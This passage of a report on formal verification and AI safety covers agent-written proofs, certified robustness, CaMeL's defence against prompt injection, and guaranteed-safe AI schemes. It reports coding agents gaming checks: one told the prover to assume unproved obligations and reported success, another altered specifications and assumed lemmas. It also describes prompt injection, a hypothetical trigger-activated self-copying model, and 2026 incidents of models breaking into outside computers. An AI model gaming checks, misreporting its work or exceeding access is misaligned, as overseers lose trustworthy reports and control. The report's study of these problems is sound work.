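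Larger models may do better than the small ones in these experiments. He and colleagues gave the theorem about swapping capabilities to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both failed, but newer models have since produced much longer proofs in mathematics. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a blog post from September 2026, discusses a 166-page proof, which OpenAI had just announced, about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI also published a Lean version, which took 17 hours to write. By the post's rule of thumb, people would have needed 132,800 hours.

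That estimate is rough. It starts from a 2005 figure of 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook and assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long. It also compares hours of human work with elapsed time, without accounting for how many machines OpenAI used. Even if it is ten times too high, one person would have needed about seven years to do the job. The achievement is harder to apply to software, because the Lean version followed a detailed written proof of an agreed theorem, while a new program usually has no written proof and no agreed statement of what to prove.

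### Security software written by agents

Tobias Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, gave agents a larger share of the job. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how the agents wrote security software from published standards, along with its specifications, invariants and proofs. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 at first and later on Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp chose the general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs himself.

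The agents worked in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. Its prover divides a program into proof obligations, which are small statements such as "this position always lies inside the array". Automatic solvers then try to prove each one. If a solver fails, the agents get an error message, often with a counterexample, and revise the code or add an invariant. The agents wrote proofs in Isabelle for a few obligations that the solvers couldn't prove.

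The prover verified all 49,280 obligations in 77,700 lines of code. About a tenth of them belong to a data structure that a person programmed and specified. The rest cover encryption, digital signatures, and several network protocols, including TLS 1.3 and SSH, which people use to log in to remote machines.

Most of the code has a much weaker guarantee than seL4. The agents proved functional correctness for a few components with simple mathematics, such as the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange. For the new post-quantum schemes and all the network protocols, they proved mainly that the program never makes certain run-time errors, such as reading outside an array or letting a number overflow. A program with this proof can still compute the wrong answer, but the proof goes further than Rust's run-time checks because it establishes that the program never even tries to read outside an array.

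Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than verifying comparable code by hand. The estimate rests on one comparison, which he calls only illustrative. A junior developer took about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a similar version of an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. Philipp spent about six hours supervising an agent that did the same, which gives the factor of 40. He halved this to get the lower figure, allowing for time spent reviewing the results and preparing the agent's instructions. The estimate doesn't cover full functional correctness, which would take more work to specify.

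Some of the proved code was wrong. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's program packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest. The program passed every proof and the standard's test values for that size. Philipp discovered the error when he ran the tests for the larger sizes.

The SSH program had a subtler fault. The SSH standard requires programs to derive encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. All the proofs succeeded, and so did the opening exchange with OpenSSH, which doesn't depend on those keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If Philipp had tested the program only against a second copy of itself, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error.

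Neither fault is evidence against functional correctness proofs, because the agents hadn't attempted one for either program. But the agents also wrote the specifications, and an agent that misreads the standard can make the same mistake in both the specification and the code. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications in a form a prover can read, so that agents don't have to translate them from English.

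The agents also tried to get around the checks. When one of them couldn't prove some obligations for ML-KEM, it inserted a command that told the prover to assume they were true, then reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and forbade it in the agents' instructions. The agent later began excluding parts of the code from the proof. He couldn't ban that automatically, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, has to be left out. The prover never accepted a false deduction, but the agent had changed what the prover was asked to prove. The buyer of such software therefore still needs to read the assumptions and exclusions.

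Philipp combined many of these components into a working chat program with its own network and graphics code. It runs on Muen, a small separation kernel, without an ordinary operating system. Agents wrote most of the system, but it isn't completely verified. Nobody has proved that its protocols keep messages secret, and the proofs don't cover some of its code.

### Cheaper proofs and the forecast of wide use

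In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that language models would bring formal verification into the mainstream in the foreseeable future. He argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users bear the cost of the bugs, and that much cheaper proofs would change this. He also expects demand for proofs to grow, because models write a lot of code and he would rather have a proof that it is correct than a human review.

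Arnaud Spiwack, a programmer with a doctorate in the field, tried this way of working on a small project, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), he reports that he wrote the specifications and let an agent write nearly all the code and every proof. This was considerably faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but he thinks he would have finished even sooner if he had programmed it himself without a proof.

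One small experiment can't settle whether verification slows programmers down, but Spiwack compared using the agent with writing unproved code, not with writing proofs by hand. Most software companies would make the same comparison, because they write unproved code now.

Spiwack spent much of his time on the specification. His main invariant, about 50 lines long, was wrong, and he found out only after the agent had spent a long time trying to prove it. The agent also altered his specifications and assumed lemmas it should have proved. Once it copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. He still had to read the code, because code can meet a specification of the right answer and still be very slow. He concludes that writing specifications takes expertise beyond programming skill, and discloses an interest, since he has services to sell.

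Kleppmann predicted that the difficulty would move to defining the specification, which he considered vastly easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is probably true of an encryption algorithm with a published standard, but it is less clear for a program whose owners have never agreed on what it should do in unusual cases.

In the earlier example, the payments company would have paid $3 million for a proof of its core that saved it $0.8 million. Suppose $2 million of that price was for writing proofs and $1 million was for working out the specification and reviewing it. If models make proof-writing 20 times cheaper, the total falls to $1.1 million, and the company still won't buy. Even if proof-writing were free, the remaining $1 million would exceed the savings. These numbers are invented, but in any project the total can't fall below the costs that models don't reduce.

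Program size is another limit. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumes, based on experience with seL4, that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code. A hundredfold fall in cost would then let people verify programs only ten times as large for the same money. The essay estimates that if models made the work ten times faster, a huge effort might verify about 500,000 lines, while Linux has about 40 million. The calculation may be too pessimistic for software that is easier to divide into parts than seL4.

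The essay also argues that cheaper proofs probably wouldn't be enough to get verified code into use. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, but few people adopted it. Programs written for OpenSSL would have needed rewriting to use it. Models could help with the rewriting, but somebody would still have to pay for a proof that benefits everyone.

Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* makes a different objection. It agrees that language models are making proofs abundant, but argues that the proofs often don't fit together. Researchers have built dozens of incompatible mathematical models of C, for instance, so a theorem about a program may not connect to a theorem about its compiler. Galois recommends building shared foundations. It sells verification work and could expect to be paid for building them, but the problem is real, since seL4's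 developers needed a special tool to extend their guarantee from C to machine code.

Projects that already have proofs, and must repair them whenever the code changes, may benefit soonest from language models. Spiwack found agents effective at such repairs because they can follow the consequences of a change from file to file and add any small lemmas that are missing. Most of the specification already exists in these projects, and the agent can imitate the old proofs. However, Spiwack usually used up a week's computing allowance in less than two days, and he guesses that generating the proofs took about a hundred times as much computing as generating the program.

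## Attempts to prove AI systems safe

The models in the previous section wrote proofs about ordinary programs. Proving something about an AI system is harder, and people who argue about whether it is possible often have different goals in mind, so success at one is easy to mistake for progress on another. Some want to prove facts about the trained network, a very long list of numbers used to turn inputs into outputs. Others try to guarantee the behaviour of the surrounding software that controls what the network can read and do. The most ambitious proposals concern effects in the world, such as whether a power grid stays up while an AI system runs it.

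### Certificates for image classifiers

An attacker can usually make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Early defences went through a cycle much like penetrate and patch, in which researchers trained networks to resist known attacks and others broke most of these defences with stronger ones. A certificate can end this cycle. It is a proved bound on how a network's output can change within a stated set of inputs, so it covers every attack in that set.

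Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact strength of one way to get such a bound. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, labels them all and returns the most common label. A slightly altered image produces almost the same collection of noisy copies, so a small change can't swing the vote very far. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than

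R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the share of copies that receive the winning label, and p_B is the share that receive the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90 percent of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

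To simplify the proof, suppose there are only two labels, cat and dog, and 90 percent of the noisy copies of an image are labelled cat. Because nothing else is known about the network, the proof must assume the worst case, in which every image labelled dog lies beyond a flat boundary in the direction the attacker is moving. For 90 percent of the copies to fall on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, which is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, the boundary is still 0.34 away and 75 percent of the copies are labelled cat. The vote becomes a tie only when the attacker moves the image by 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius.

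The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.64 could alter a single value by 163 of its 255 levels or, spread evenly, alter all 150,528 values in a standard test image by less than half a level each.

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the classifier estimates them from a sample. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen high probability, and each answer requires running the network many times. The method also reduced accuracy. The results below are for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels.

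| Certified radius | Correct under every attack within the radius | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and others reported 71 percent at a radius of 0.5. They used an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. They relied on the same theorem as in 2019. Because it assumes nothing about the classifier, anyone could improve the result by using better models.

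### Verifying the network itself

Smoothing treats the network as a black box. Other tools calculate from its internal numbers. Consider a network that takes one number x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, a second does the same with −x, and the network adds the two. A tool could prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 like this:

1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the claim.
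2. Split the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.
3. In the first case, the second neuron outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1.
4. In the second case, the first neuron outputs 0, so the sum is again at most 1.

The bound in step 1 was loose because it allowed for both neurons being active at once, which can't happen. Splitting into cases rules this out, but each neuron that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so twenty can produce about a million. The best tools compute tighter bounds so that they need fewer splits, and use graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

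An annual competition shows roughly how large the neural networks are that researchers are trying to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. It was also the largest a year earlier, when seven tools took part (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

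The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some networks in the competition have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, which leaves an attacker little to vary. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are hard to verify even when tiny. The competition's two vision transformers have, by design, only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They label only about 60 percent of small photographs correctly. The task is to prove, within 100 seconds, that a photograph's label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most one level in 255. Even AutoReal's small language model has about 90,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

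Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, therefore calls the weights of modern models completely intractable to reason about. He maintains Hypothesis, a program that tests software with random inputs, and says he likes formal verification but thinks people claim too much for it. He adds that many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, while real computers round them. Rounding also led the competition's organisers to tighten their rules on counterexamples in 2026, because tools and the official checking program can round differently and so disagree about cases very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues concede that no answer to such borderline cases holds on every machine.

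The verifiers can also have bugs. In the competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but it doesn't have to give a checkable proof when it reports that a property holds. If that report is wrong, the tool loses points only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers partly make up for this by including test problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples. In 2026, second place went to vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It beat several tools that research groups had been improving for years. This suggests that language models can speed up this field as well, but it also means that users have to trust a tool whose own code nobody has verified.

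### From pixels to intentions

A certificate for a photograph of a cat guarantees that very small changes to the pixels won't change the label. It doesn't guarantee that the label was right, and it doesn't cover another photograph of the same cat.

One of the competition's problem sets is closer to what people want from a chatbot. Recent European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when a user asks. The proposers trained a small classifier to recognise this question. Its input is a list of 30 numbers that a language model produces from each sentence. The proposers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted the versions to numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

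The guarantee holds even for wordings nobody has tried, as long as they fall inside the box, but a user may ask the question in a way that falls outside it. The proof also covers only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produced the numbers. One proposal is to use such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, which is more realistic than verifying the larger systems themselves.

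A statement about a model's intentions would be much harder to prove. Suppose a model behaves well until it reads a certain phrase, and then tries to copy itself to another computer. Certificates around thousands of ordinary inputs could all be correct and still miss this behaviour, because none of those inputs contains the phrase. A verifier would need a specification that covers every input and precisely defines the forbidden behaviour. Deception is particularly hard to specify because it depends on what the speaker believes as well as on the words, so a limit on how far the output can move doesn't capture it.

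### Proofs based on how a model works

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tested whether such an explanation can shorten a proof about the network's performance. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on how often the models were right.

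The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. A computer can do this for a model that takes four numbers from 0 to 63, which has 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. No computer could do it for a model that takes long texts as input.

An explanation of the model can reduce this work. In outline, the model gives most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A verifier can check separately that larger numbers attract more attention than smaller ones and that the copying works. If both are true by a wide enough margin, the verifier can check the 4,096 pairs of numbers instead of every combination of four.

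Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding led to tighter limits. The difficulty was that the small errors left over in each part of the model had no structure anyone could describe. If ten parts can each shift the output by 0.1 in an unknown direction, the shifts mostly cancel in practice and typically total about 0.3. But without a description of the errors, a proof has to allow for all ten shifts going the same way, which gives 1.0. A larger model has many more such errors, and the proved limit can become too weak to be useful.

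*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), a follow-up by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, dealt with a type of layer that the earlier proofs had avoided. Its models add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, which is still a toy problem. Even some supporters of formal methods consider the results so far close to negative, because the work needed for the proofs grew almost with the cube of a model's width, so a model ten times as wide needs nearly a thousand times as much. The research is a long way from a guarantee about a system that people use, but it may still be worth doing because proof length is an objective measure of how well somebody has understood a network.

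### CaMeL and untrusted text

Developers can get a useful guarantee without understanding the network by restricting what it can do. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, applies this approach to assistants that read emails and documents and act on them.

It addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an assistant will read. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send meeting notes to Priya, whose address is in her latest email, when an attacker has sent an email telling the assistant to forward the user's passwords instead. An ordinary assistant reads the request and the emails with the same model, and may follow the attacker's instructions. Developers can train the model to ignore such instructions, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will ignore ones nobody has tried.

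*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how the original design divides the work:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find Priya's email, extract the address, send the notes there.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and extracts the address. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
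4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks a security policy and allows or refuses the action.

The attacker can't add a step that sends the passwords, because the model that wrote the program never reads the email. But the attacker could still trick the quarantined model into extracting the wrong address. The labels and policies are meant to prevent this. If the policy lets only people who attended the meeting receive the notes, the interpreter will refuse to send them to a stranger.

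This guarantee is robust in the sense used in this report because it covers every possible wording of the attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing such assistants. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with the guarantee, while an unprotected system completed 84 percent, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the unprotected system could do. This loss may shrink, because much of it depends on how well the privileged model writes programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to groups of cooperating agents, predicts that better models will reduce it.

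CaMeL isolates untrusted parts much as seL4 did on the DARPA helicopter, and it has similar limits. If an email contains a false sales figure, the quarantined model may repeat it in a summary without breaking any policy. Somebody also has to write the policies, and can make them so strict that they block legitimate work or so loose that they let data out. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter, which is ordinary software that can have bugs.

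Policies also run only when a tool is about to act, so the interpreter may stop a task halfway, for example after cancelling a meeting but before booking the new one. *CaMeLoT* adds rules about the order of events so that software can check a plan before the plan runs.

For alignment, CaMeL's biggest limit is that it relies on the privileged model to write a program that serves the user. It protects the assistant from outsiders but gives the assistant's owner much less protection from the assistant itself. The policies would still restrict a privileged model with aims of its own, but the model could choose the most harmful plan they allow.

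### World model, specification and verifier

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro wanted protection from the AI system itself, and in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) they called mathematical proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Omohundro and others, sets out a more general scheme with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

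A heating controller is a simple example. In the world model, the controller halves the room's distance from the target temperature each minute, and the weather then shifts the temperature by at most 1 degree. The specification requires the room to stay within 2 degrees of the target. If the room is within 2 degrees now, a minute later it is at most 2 / 2 + 1 = 2 degrees away. So a room that starts in the permitted range stays in it forever.

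The verifier has to check only one line of arithmetic, however the controller works. In the full scheme, an AI system would have to submit such a proof with each action or plan, and a simple program called a gatekeeper would block anything without a valid one. The AI could be arbitrarily large and opaque, since nobody would need to verify its weights. The scheme depends on the machine-written proofs discussed earlier, because people could never write so many by hand.

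Real specifications would usually involve probabilities. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests comparing the risk of harm with the risk if the system did nothing. In symbols, the verifier would have to establish that

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is the extra risk people have agreed to accept. Both probabilities come from the world model. If somebody leaves a window open and the room cools by 3 degrees in a minute, the theorem about the heating controller is still true but the room is cold. This is the false assumption from the first section, and most of the debate is about whether it can be avoided in cases more serious than a cold room.

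### The argument over modelling the world

Critics of the scheme begin with biology because its supporters used DNA synthesis machines as an example. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want each machine to prove that the DNA it makes is safe for humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material inside people does.

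Other critics point out how little of a human body anyone can simulate. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one bacterial cell that biologists had stripped down to little more than the genes it needs to survive. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus may take years to do harm. Even a perfect model would need accurate starting data. Scientists at Google and Harvard mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

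The same critics think threats involving people are harder still. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread false beliefs, a verifier would have to know who will read it, where they will repeat it and what they already think. A true statement can mislead when somebody quotes it out of context, so it isn't even clear what the specification should forbid.

A co-author of the 2023 paper replied that the DNA objection is aimed at something the paper never proposed. The intention was for a biosafety board to draw up a list of permitted sequences. The machine would only need a proof that it can't make anything else, even if a hostile AI controls the computer connected to it.

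This is a good reply, and it replaces an impossible proof with one that resembles existing work on kernels and secure hardware. But it leaves the biological judgement to people. The proof shows only that the machine follows the list, whose safety depends on the board's knowledge. A strict list would also stop researchers from making harmless new sequences, and it wouldn't affect older machines that will make any sequence.

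Supporters also argue that engineers already handle a complicated world by designing things to be predictable. Chip makers, for instance, follow design rules that give them strong confidence in how a chip will behave. This works because they control how the chips are made and can test them in large numbers. The approach should carry over fairly well to a factory or power station, but much less well to an assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody controls what those people do.

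Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the scheme moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would prefer people to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong. However, a written model gives reviewers a list of assumptions to attack, an advantage that Murray and van Oorschot noted for proofs in general.

Critics argue that proofs will give little protection if the world is too complicated to model. Omohundro's side answers that a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, because a powerful enough AI will find the flaws. Both can be right, in which case a proof is needed but may not be possible, and the remaining options are to rely on weaker evidence or not to use the system for that task.

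Finally, Hatfield-Dodds questions the idea that AI should write verified software to do a job instead of doing the job itself. He supports this where it works, but doubts that explicit programs can compete with machine learning at the things it does best. He adds that a tool becomes an agent as soon as somebody asks it, in a loop, for the best next action. Supporters of the idea accept that this conversion is easy, and propose protecting the machines and networks that an agent would need to use.

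### Proof as one layer of defence

Some people who apply formal methods to AI security propose to verify the software that a hostile AI would attack, such as SSH. They don't expect anyone to prove that a large network is correct or to write human values as a formula.

They also want to use proofs to restrict what an AI system can output. The AI could hand over a program only with a proof that the program meets a specification written by the AI's overseers. They would begin with programs that take an input, return an answer and do nothing else, because a complete specification is much easier to write for a sorting routine than for a program that sends emails. They expect leaks through timing and other side channels, so they treat proof as one of several layers of defence. The plan depends on AI systems becoming extremely good at writing proofs before they become capable of escaping such restrictions.

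This approach wouldn't guarantee that an AI is safe, but it needs only kinds of proof that already exist. An AI that can't break into a power station's computers has fewer ways to do harm, whatever its goals. The same protection works against human attackers, so people have a reason to pay for it even if they doubt that AI is dangerous. But it doesn't prevent harm an AI could do through permitted channels, such as by giving persuasive but bad advice.

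### How the British programme changed

The largest practical attempt at the guaranteed-safe scheme also moved in this direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

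The programme began with theory in mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects, many of them in abstract mathematics, to develop a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning that would use this language, and invited bids by 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

ARIA never awarded the money. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills the grant was meant to produce, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

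ARIA then dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was based on the idea that developers might not release the riskiest AI openly, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to help AI agents produce verified software and hardware, and is due to end in late 2027.

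Its work on physical systems had not gone far by then. ARIA's featured example is a team studying the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified possible uses, and is now working with companies to test them. This is useful preparation, but much of it went into finding out what a world model should contain, the part critics expected to be hard. Dalrymple's leading idea for the new phase was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

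ARIA's stated reasons for changing course were the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not a demonstration that the original scheme was impossible. Still, the change moved it from proofs about the physical world towards proofs about software, which seL4 and HACL* had already shown to be feasible.

The new plan also depends on AI in a way the gatekeeper was supposed to avoid, because agents will help people write the specifications and models as well as the proofs, and a proof checker can verify only the proofs. Ammann's open questions for the programme include how much it can gain from AI agents if they are less aligned and reliable than hoped, and whether it should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

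## The conditions for robust methods to become practical, and whether AI alignment meets them

ARIA turned from power grids to cybersecurity, a field where proof had already worked. The table compares the field's main cases on seven conditions. The first two rows are failures, since Digital cancelled its VAX kernel and TLS never adopted OAEP. The methods in the other five rows are in use.

| Case | Agreed specification | Small and built for proof | Isolation | Reuse | Little lost in use | Buyer bears the loss, or a rule compels | Years of tool-building |
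|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX security kernel | Yes, but few wanted it | Design only | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| OAEP in TLS | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| seL4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| TLS 1.3 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| CompCert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| HACL* and Fiat-Crypto | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
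| Rust in Android | Yes | Built for checking, not small | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Isolation means that a boundary lets the guarantee depend on only a small part of the system. Reuse means that one proof or checker serves many copies. "Little lost in use" covers speed, features and compatibility with older systems. Some ratings are debatable. For example, Rust gets a yes for its specification because memory safety means the same thing in every program, although nobody could write a full specification of Android.

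All five successes had an agreed specification, reuse across many copies, and years of earlier work on tools or theory. Their makers had also designed the code, protocol or programming language to be checkable. These conditions look necessary but not sufficient, since OAEP met them all and TLS still didn't adopt it. The VAX kernel met fewer, though it had a precise policy, a small core, strong isolation and enough speed for its own developers to work on it every day.

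In both failures, the adopter had no reason to act. By the earlier rule, a proof must save its buyer more than it costs. NIO and the browser makers paid little because others had funded the proofs. CompCert's customers paid more, but they had to satisfy regulators. A website that switched to OAEP would have cut off visitors with old software to prevent losses that fell mostly on other people. A low cost to the adopter and a binding requirement can therefore substitute for each other, and every success had at least one.

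Seven cases can't establish this firmly. Seven yes-or-no conditions allow 128 combinations, so many other patterns would fit the same cases. The cases aren't independent, since INRIA researchers worked on both CompCert and HACL*. Anyone who rates the cases also knows how each one ended. The cost explanation has some support outside the table, because Digital gave up for lack of a market and the TLS standard gives compatibility as the reason for keeping the old format.

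### A specification people agree on

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of IND-CCA, cryptographers' agreed definition of secure encryption. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes one obstacle in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Developers train many AI systems to increase a score called a reward, and he thinks there is probably no reward they could build that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, adds that alignment will need formal treatment of problems nobody has thought of yet.

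A narrower specification is easier to write. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's dialogue on security, suggests that an AI system should use only methods an operator has already approved. A list of forbidden methods would cover only the dangers someone had thought of. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers. Most happened during tests, and a one-line rule against contacting any machine outside the test would have forbidden those.

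That rule would be useless for an assistant whose job is to email strangers and book flights. It also wouldn't stop a model from giving dishonest advice. Developers can specify what a system may access much more easily than what goals it should have, and only specifications of access resemble those in the table.

### Networks that nobody wrote

seL4's designers moved memory management out of the kernel and switched off interrupts to make the proof manageable. AI developers can't edit a network like this. They choose its layout, its training data and the reward, and training then sets billions of numbers whose roles nobody planned. They also have a reason to make networks bigger, whereas seL4's designers gained by removing code. Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky's, points out in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that deep learning systems have repeatedly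 improved more through scale than through changes of design.

Developers do control what training selects for. Christiano compares training to animal breeding. He expects that people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the range of human behaviour we know, but might not be far beyond it. Developers could in principle also select for networks that are easier to check, and use the length of compact proofs to measure progress. But researchers have tried such proofs only on toy networks. Nobody has trained a leading model to be easy to check, and such a model might be much less capable. Alignment is further from meeting this condition than any other in the table.

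### Isolation

On DARPA's helicopter, a small, formally verified kernel isolated the camera software from the flight controls. CaMeL puts a similar barrier around a language model, and gatekeepers would do the same for more powerful systems. The 2026 incidents are a good argument for such barriers. Meta said a misconfiguration during a security test had given its Muse model access to the internet. According to KTVU, the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied partly on a previously unknown vulnerability. A proof might have ruled out that vulnerability without anyone having to discover it first.

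But an AI system that runs a company's accounts is more like the helicopter's flight controls than its camera, because it could do damage through the very work it is assigned. To prevent that damage, the barrier would have to distinguish bad payments from good ones, which requires much of the judgement people wanted from the AI.

### Reuse and tools

Alignment easily meets the reuse condition, because a few companies' models account for most AI use. If a guarantee for one model cost $500 million and 100 million people used that model, the guarantee would cost $5 per user.

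But companies replace their models often. If a proof takes 18 months and a new model comes out every six, the proof will be three versions late, like the Orange Book ratings that Neumann complained about. So the method would have to carry over from one model to the next, as Fiat-Crypto's generator does from one curve to another. Pope thinks that current alignment techniques do carry over, and that new types of model will need only ordinary engineering adjustments. But he was writing about practical techniques that come without guarantees, and a guarantee might be harder to transfer because it would depend on details of the network that change with each training run.

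Alignment's record on tools is mixed. seL4's developers started from an existing proof assistant and spent nine person-years on reusable tools and libraries. Christiano argued in 2022 against concluding that alignment is hopeless, because society had put very little total effort into it and researchers already had small models of alignment failures to experiment on and clear theoretical questions to answer. They have more to work with now. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Alignment researchers still don't know what their tools should establish, whereas seL4's toolmakers knew what a finished proof would look like.

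### What alignment costs and who pays

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the second of Yudkowsky's dialogues, gives a gloomy estimate of how much robustness slows a project. A novel project that takes security seriously should expect to take at least 50 percent or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less. It also has to attempt less. Yudkowsky says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does. He argues that careful teams can't be faster as a general rule, because anyone could make a fast, careful method faster still by leaving out the care.

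Google's experience with Rust is a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's view of security. Its programmers got Rust changes through review faster than C++ changes. They could have bypassed some of the compiler's checks by marking code unsafe, but this would have saved them little time, because the checks catch mistakes that take time to fix later. Memory safety is only one security property, so Yudkowsky could still be right about the rest.

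Alignment may similarly pay for itself, up to a point. Customers want a model that does what they asked and nothing else, and OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over unauthorised behaviour. But Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. If so, customers will pay for good behaviour they can observe, and nobody will have a commercial reason to provide more than that.

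*Security Mindset* found that support from an organisation's leaders predicted its rate of security defects better than anything else. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect report without fixing the defect. Most leaders had weaker reasons to care. For example, the retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered.

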